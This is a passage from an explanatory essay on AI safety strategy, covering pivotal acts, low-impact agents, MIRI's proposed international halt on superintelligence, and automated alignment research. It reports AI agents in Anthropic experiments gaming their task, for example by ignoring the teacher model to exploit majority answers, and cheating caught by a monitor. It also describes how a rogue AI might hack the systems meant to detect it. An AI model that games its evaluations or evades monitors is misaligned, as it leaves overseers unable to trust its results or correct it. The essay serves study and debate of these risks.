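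Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Other commenters worried about false alarms, especially if the device were in one country and the suspected AI in another. They also pointed out that any system able to recognize a rogue AI would probably be complex enough that the AI could hack it.

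These are good questions, but many of them apply at least as strongly to one company acting alone. Critch's process would give more people a chance to notice a mistake and refuse to take part, but the final result would be no smaller, since modest contributions add up. The protection comes from many groups having to agree, which is a political safeguard rather than a technical one.

Some critics also argue that looking for one decisive act is a mistake. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding many layers of protection, and a heroic intervention is useful only when those layers have failed. Defenders of the concept reply that many vaguely helpful measures may never end the danger, and that asking for a pivotal act forces people to say how the danger would end. Both points seem right, since a plan can consist of many small measures and still explain why together they would be enough.

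### The temptation for the operators

A task-limited AI follows its operators' orders, including bad ones. According to Arbital, its operators face temptation for as long as they use it, because they can always give it another task, whereas the designers of a Sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building it.

A pivotal act would make the operators more tempted to keep control. Once they had stopped every rival project, they would have the only advanced AI in the world, and nobody else could stop them. They might sincerely want to make one more improvement before giving up control, and then want to make another.

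An impact penalty would not solve this problem. The operators choose the tasks, the penalty weight and the exemptions, so they could exempt a seizure of power as easily as a cure. The version that measures the agent's own power could miss the seizure entirely if the agent gave all the power it gained to the operators. A reliable penalty might make the system more attractive to a dictator, because the system would be less likely to do anything the dictator hadn't ordered.

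*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that people could use AI for surveillance, propaganda and oppression, leading to extreme concentrations of power. It regards the permanent loss of human control to AI as a greater danger, because humanity could probably survive these abuses. That comparison helps explain why someone might accept the risk of a pivotal act, but it doesn't make the operators more trustworthy. The obvious remedy is to require several independent groups to approve each order, which would mean a single laboratory could no longer act alone.

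### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI no longer puts most of its effort into finding a technical solution. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, it had long placed more hope in a solution that used aligned AI, because a worldwide halt would obviously be difficult to negotiate and enforce. It changed its priorities in 2023 because its leaders had become more pessimistic about technical research, while the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Its leaders still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but they thought every other approach was less likely to.

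Bensinger's public position has moved in the same direction. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. This doesn't contradict his case for limited systems, which was about what developers should do with very little time, whereas a halt would give them more.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement between the United States and China, which other countries would join later. The agreement's limits depend on the number of calculations used to train a model.

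- Above 10²² calculations, inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10²³, developers may not give an existing model further training.
- Above 10²⁴, they may not train a model at all. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times this amount.

Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored facilities. This is feasible partly because NVIDIA designs most AI chips and one company, TSMC, makes them. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facilities.

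The agreement would use governments to achieve what people want from a pivotal act. It would also partly address the operators' temptation, because the United States and China would have to agree on major decisions, and inspectors from both would have to approve any large training run. But it could give the two governments a great deal of power over everyone else.

In the published version of *An International Agreement*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) write that they believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet and that better training methods could make the limits less effective. In September 2026, US lawmakers introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).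 The bill shows that the idea has some support in Washington, but enforcing a worldwide ban is much harder than proposing a national one.

Low-impact agents would have a smaller role under a halt. They could do permitted work in medicine and science, and might help design better ways to verify the agreement. They would not have to overpower anyone, so designers could limit them much more strictly than agents built for a pivotal act.

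### AI that works on alignment

The most developed current proposal for using limited AI to reduce the danger is to have it do alignment research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labor for this. The work can have a small physical footprint, and the AI needs little power beyond some computer time.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost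 of about $18,000.

The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which the agents hadn't practiced on. But it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a full-sized commercial model. The agents also tried to cheat. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer.

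In a later experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to fix misbehavior directly. They had Claude agents work on ten problems that public tests can measure, such as deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes using one chip, and used the test results to improve it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Methods from experienced human researchers closed 20%, although the humans could not revise their methods after seeing the results.

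Anthropic also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each generation of AI can help align the next. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, or 2.4%, and Anthropic warns that future models may be harder to monitor.

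The results are strongest where methods can be tested automatically. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the most important judgments can't be tested this way. Before deploying a much more capable AI, people would have to decide whether all the evidence shows that it is safe, and they couldn't find out by letting it try to cause a catastrophe. Training rewards an AI for research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

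Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if a new AI is safe as if it is secretly pursuing its own aims. If the chance that the AI is unsafe starts at 50%, ten independent results would reduce it to about 0.1%. But if all ten studies depend on the same assumption, and so provide no more evidence than one study would, the chance only falls to 33%. AIs that do research are especially likely to share assumptions if they had the same training.

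*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments and improving particular systems from the conceptual work of figuring out what alignment means and how to measure it. Current agents are best suited to running experiments. Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating the conceptual work well would nearly solve the alignment problem, but that this is harder because nobody has a reliable test of progress. If the available measures are poor, training an AI to score well on them could leave it less aligned than if the researchers had followed their best judgment.

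In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. The experiments fit that view because they are good evidence that AI can help correct faults people already know how to measure, but weak evidence that it could certify a system whose faults nobody can recognize.

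Alignment research also isn't a pivotal act on its own. Even a complete solution would protect people only if every developer capable of building a dangerous AI used it. The research could make a halt shorter or a pivotal act safer, but somebody would still have to deal with developers who ignored it.

### Which disagreements concern low impact

A better impact measure would settle only some of these arguments.

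| Question | What the answer mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Can a penalty allow the intended result and still prevent serious side effects? | Low impact |
| Is a limited task easier to specify than human values? | Low impact and the difficulty of alignment |
| Can an AI solve very hard problems without becoming a dangerous agent? | The difficulty of alignment |
| Can people detect mistakes in an AI's alignment research? | The difficulty of alignment |
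| Would governments agree to a halt and enforce it? | Politics |
| Should one developer be allowed to stop the others by force? | Politics and ethics |

If someone invented a perfect measure of impact and a rule that exempted exactly the right effects, Yudkowsky's original plan would become much more plausible, because an AI could be powerful enough to matter without being dangerous in the usual ways. Ngo's less agentic systems would be less necessary. Critch's objection would remain, and might become more urgent. If several companies each had an AI that would reliably disable their competitors and do nothing else, each company would have more reason to fear that another would use its AI first.
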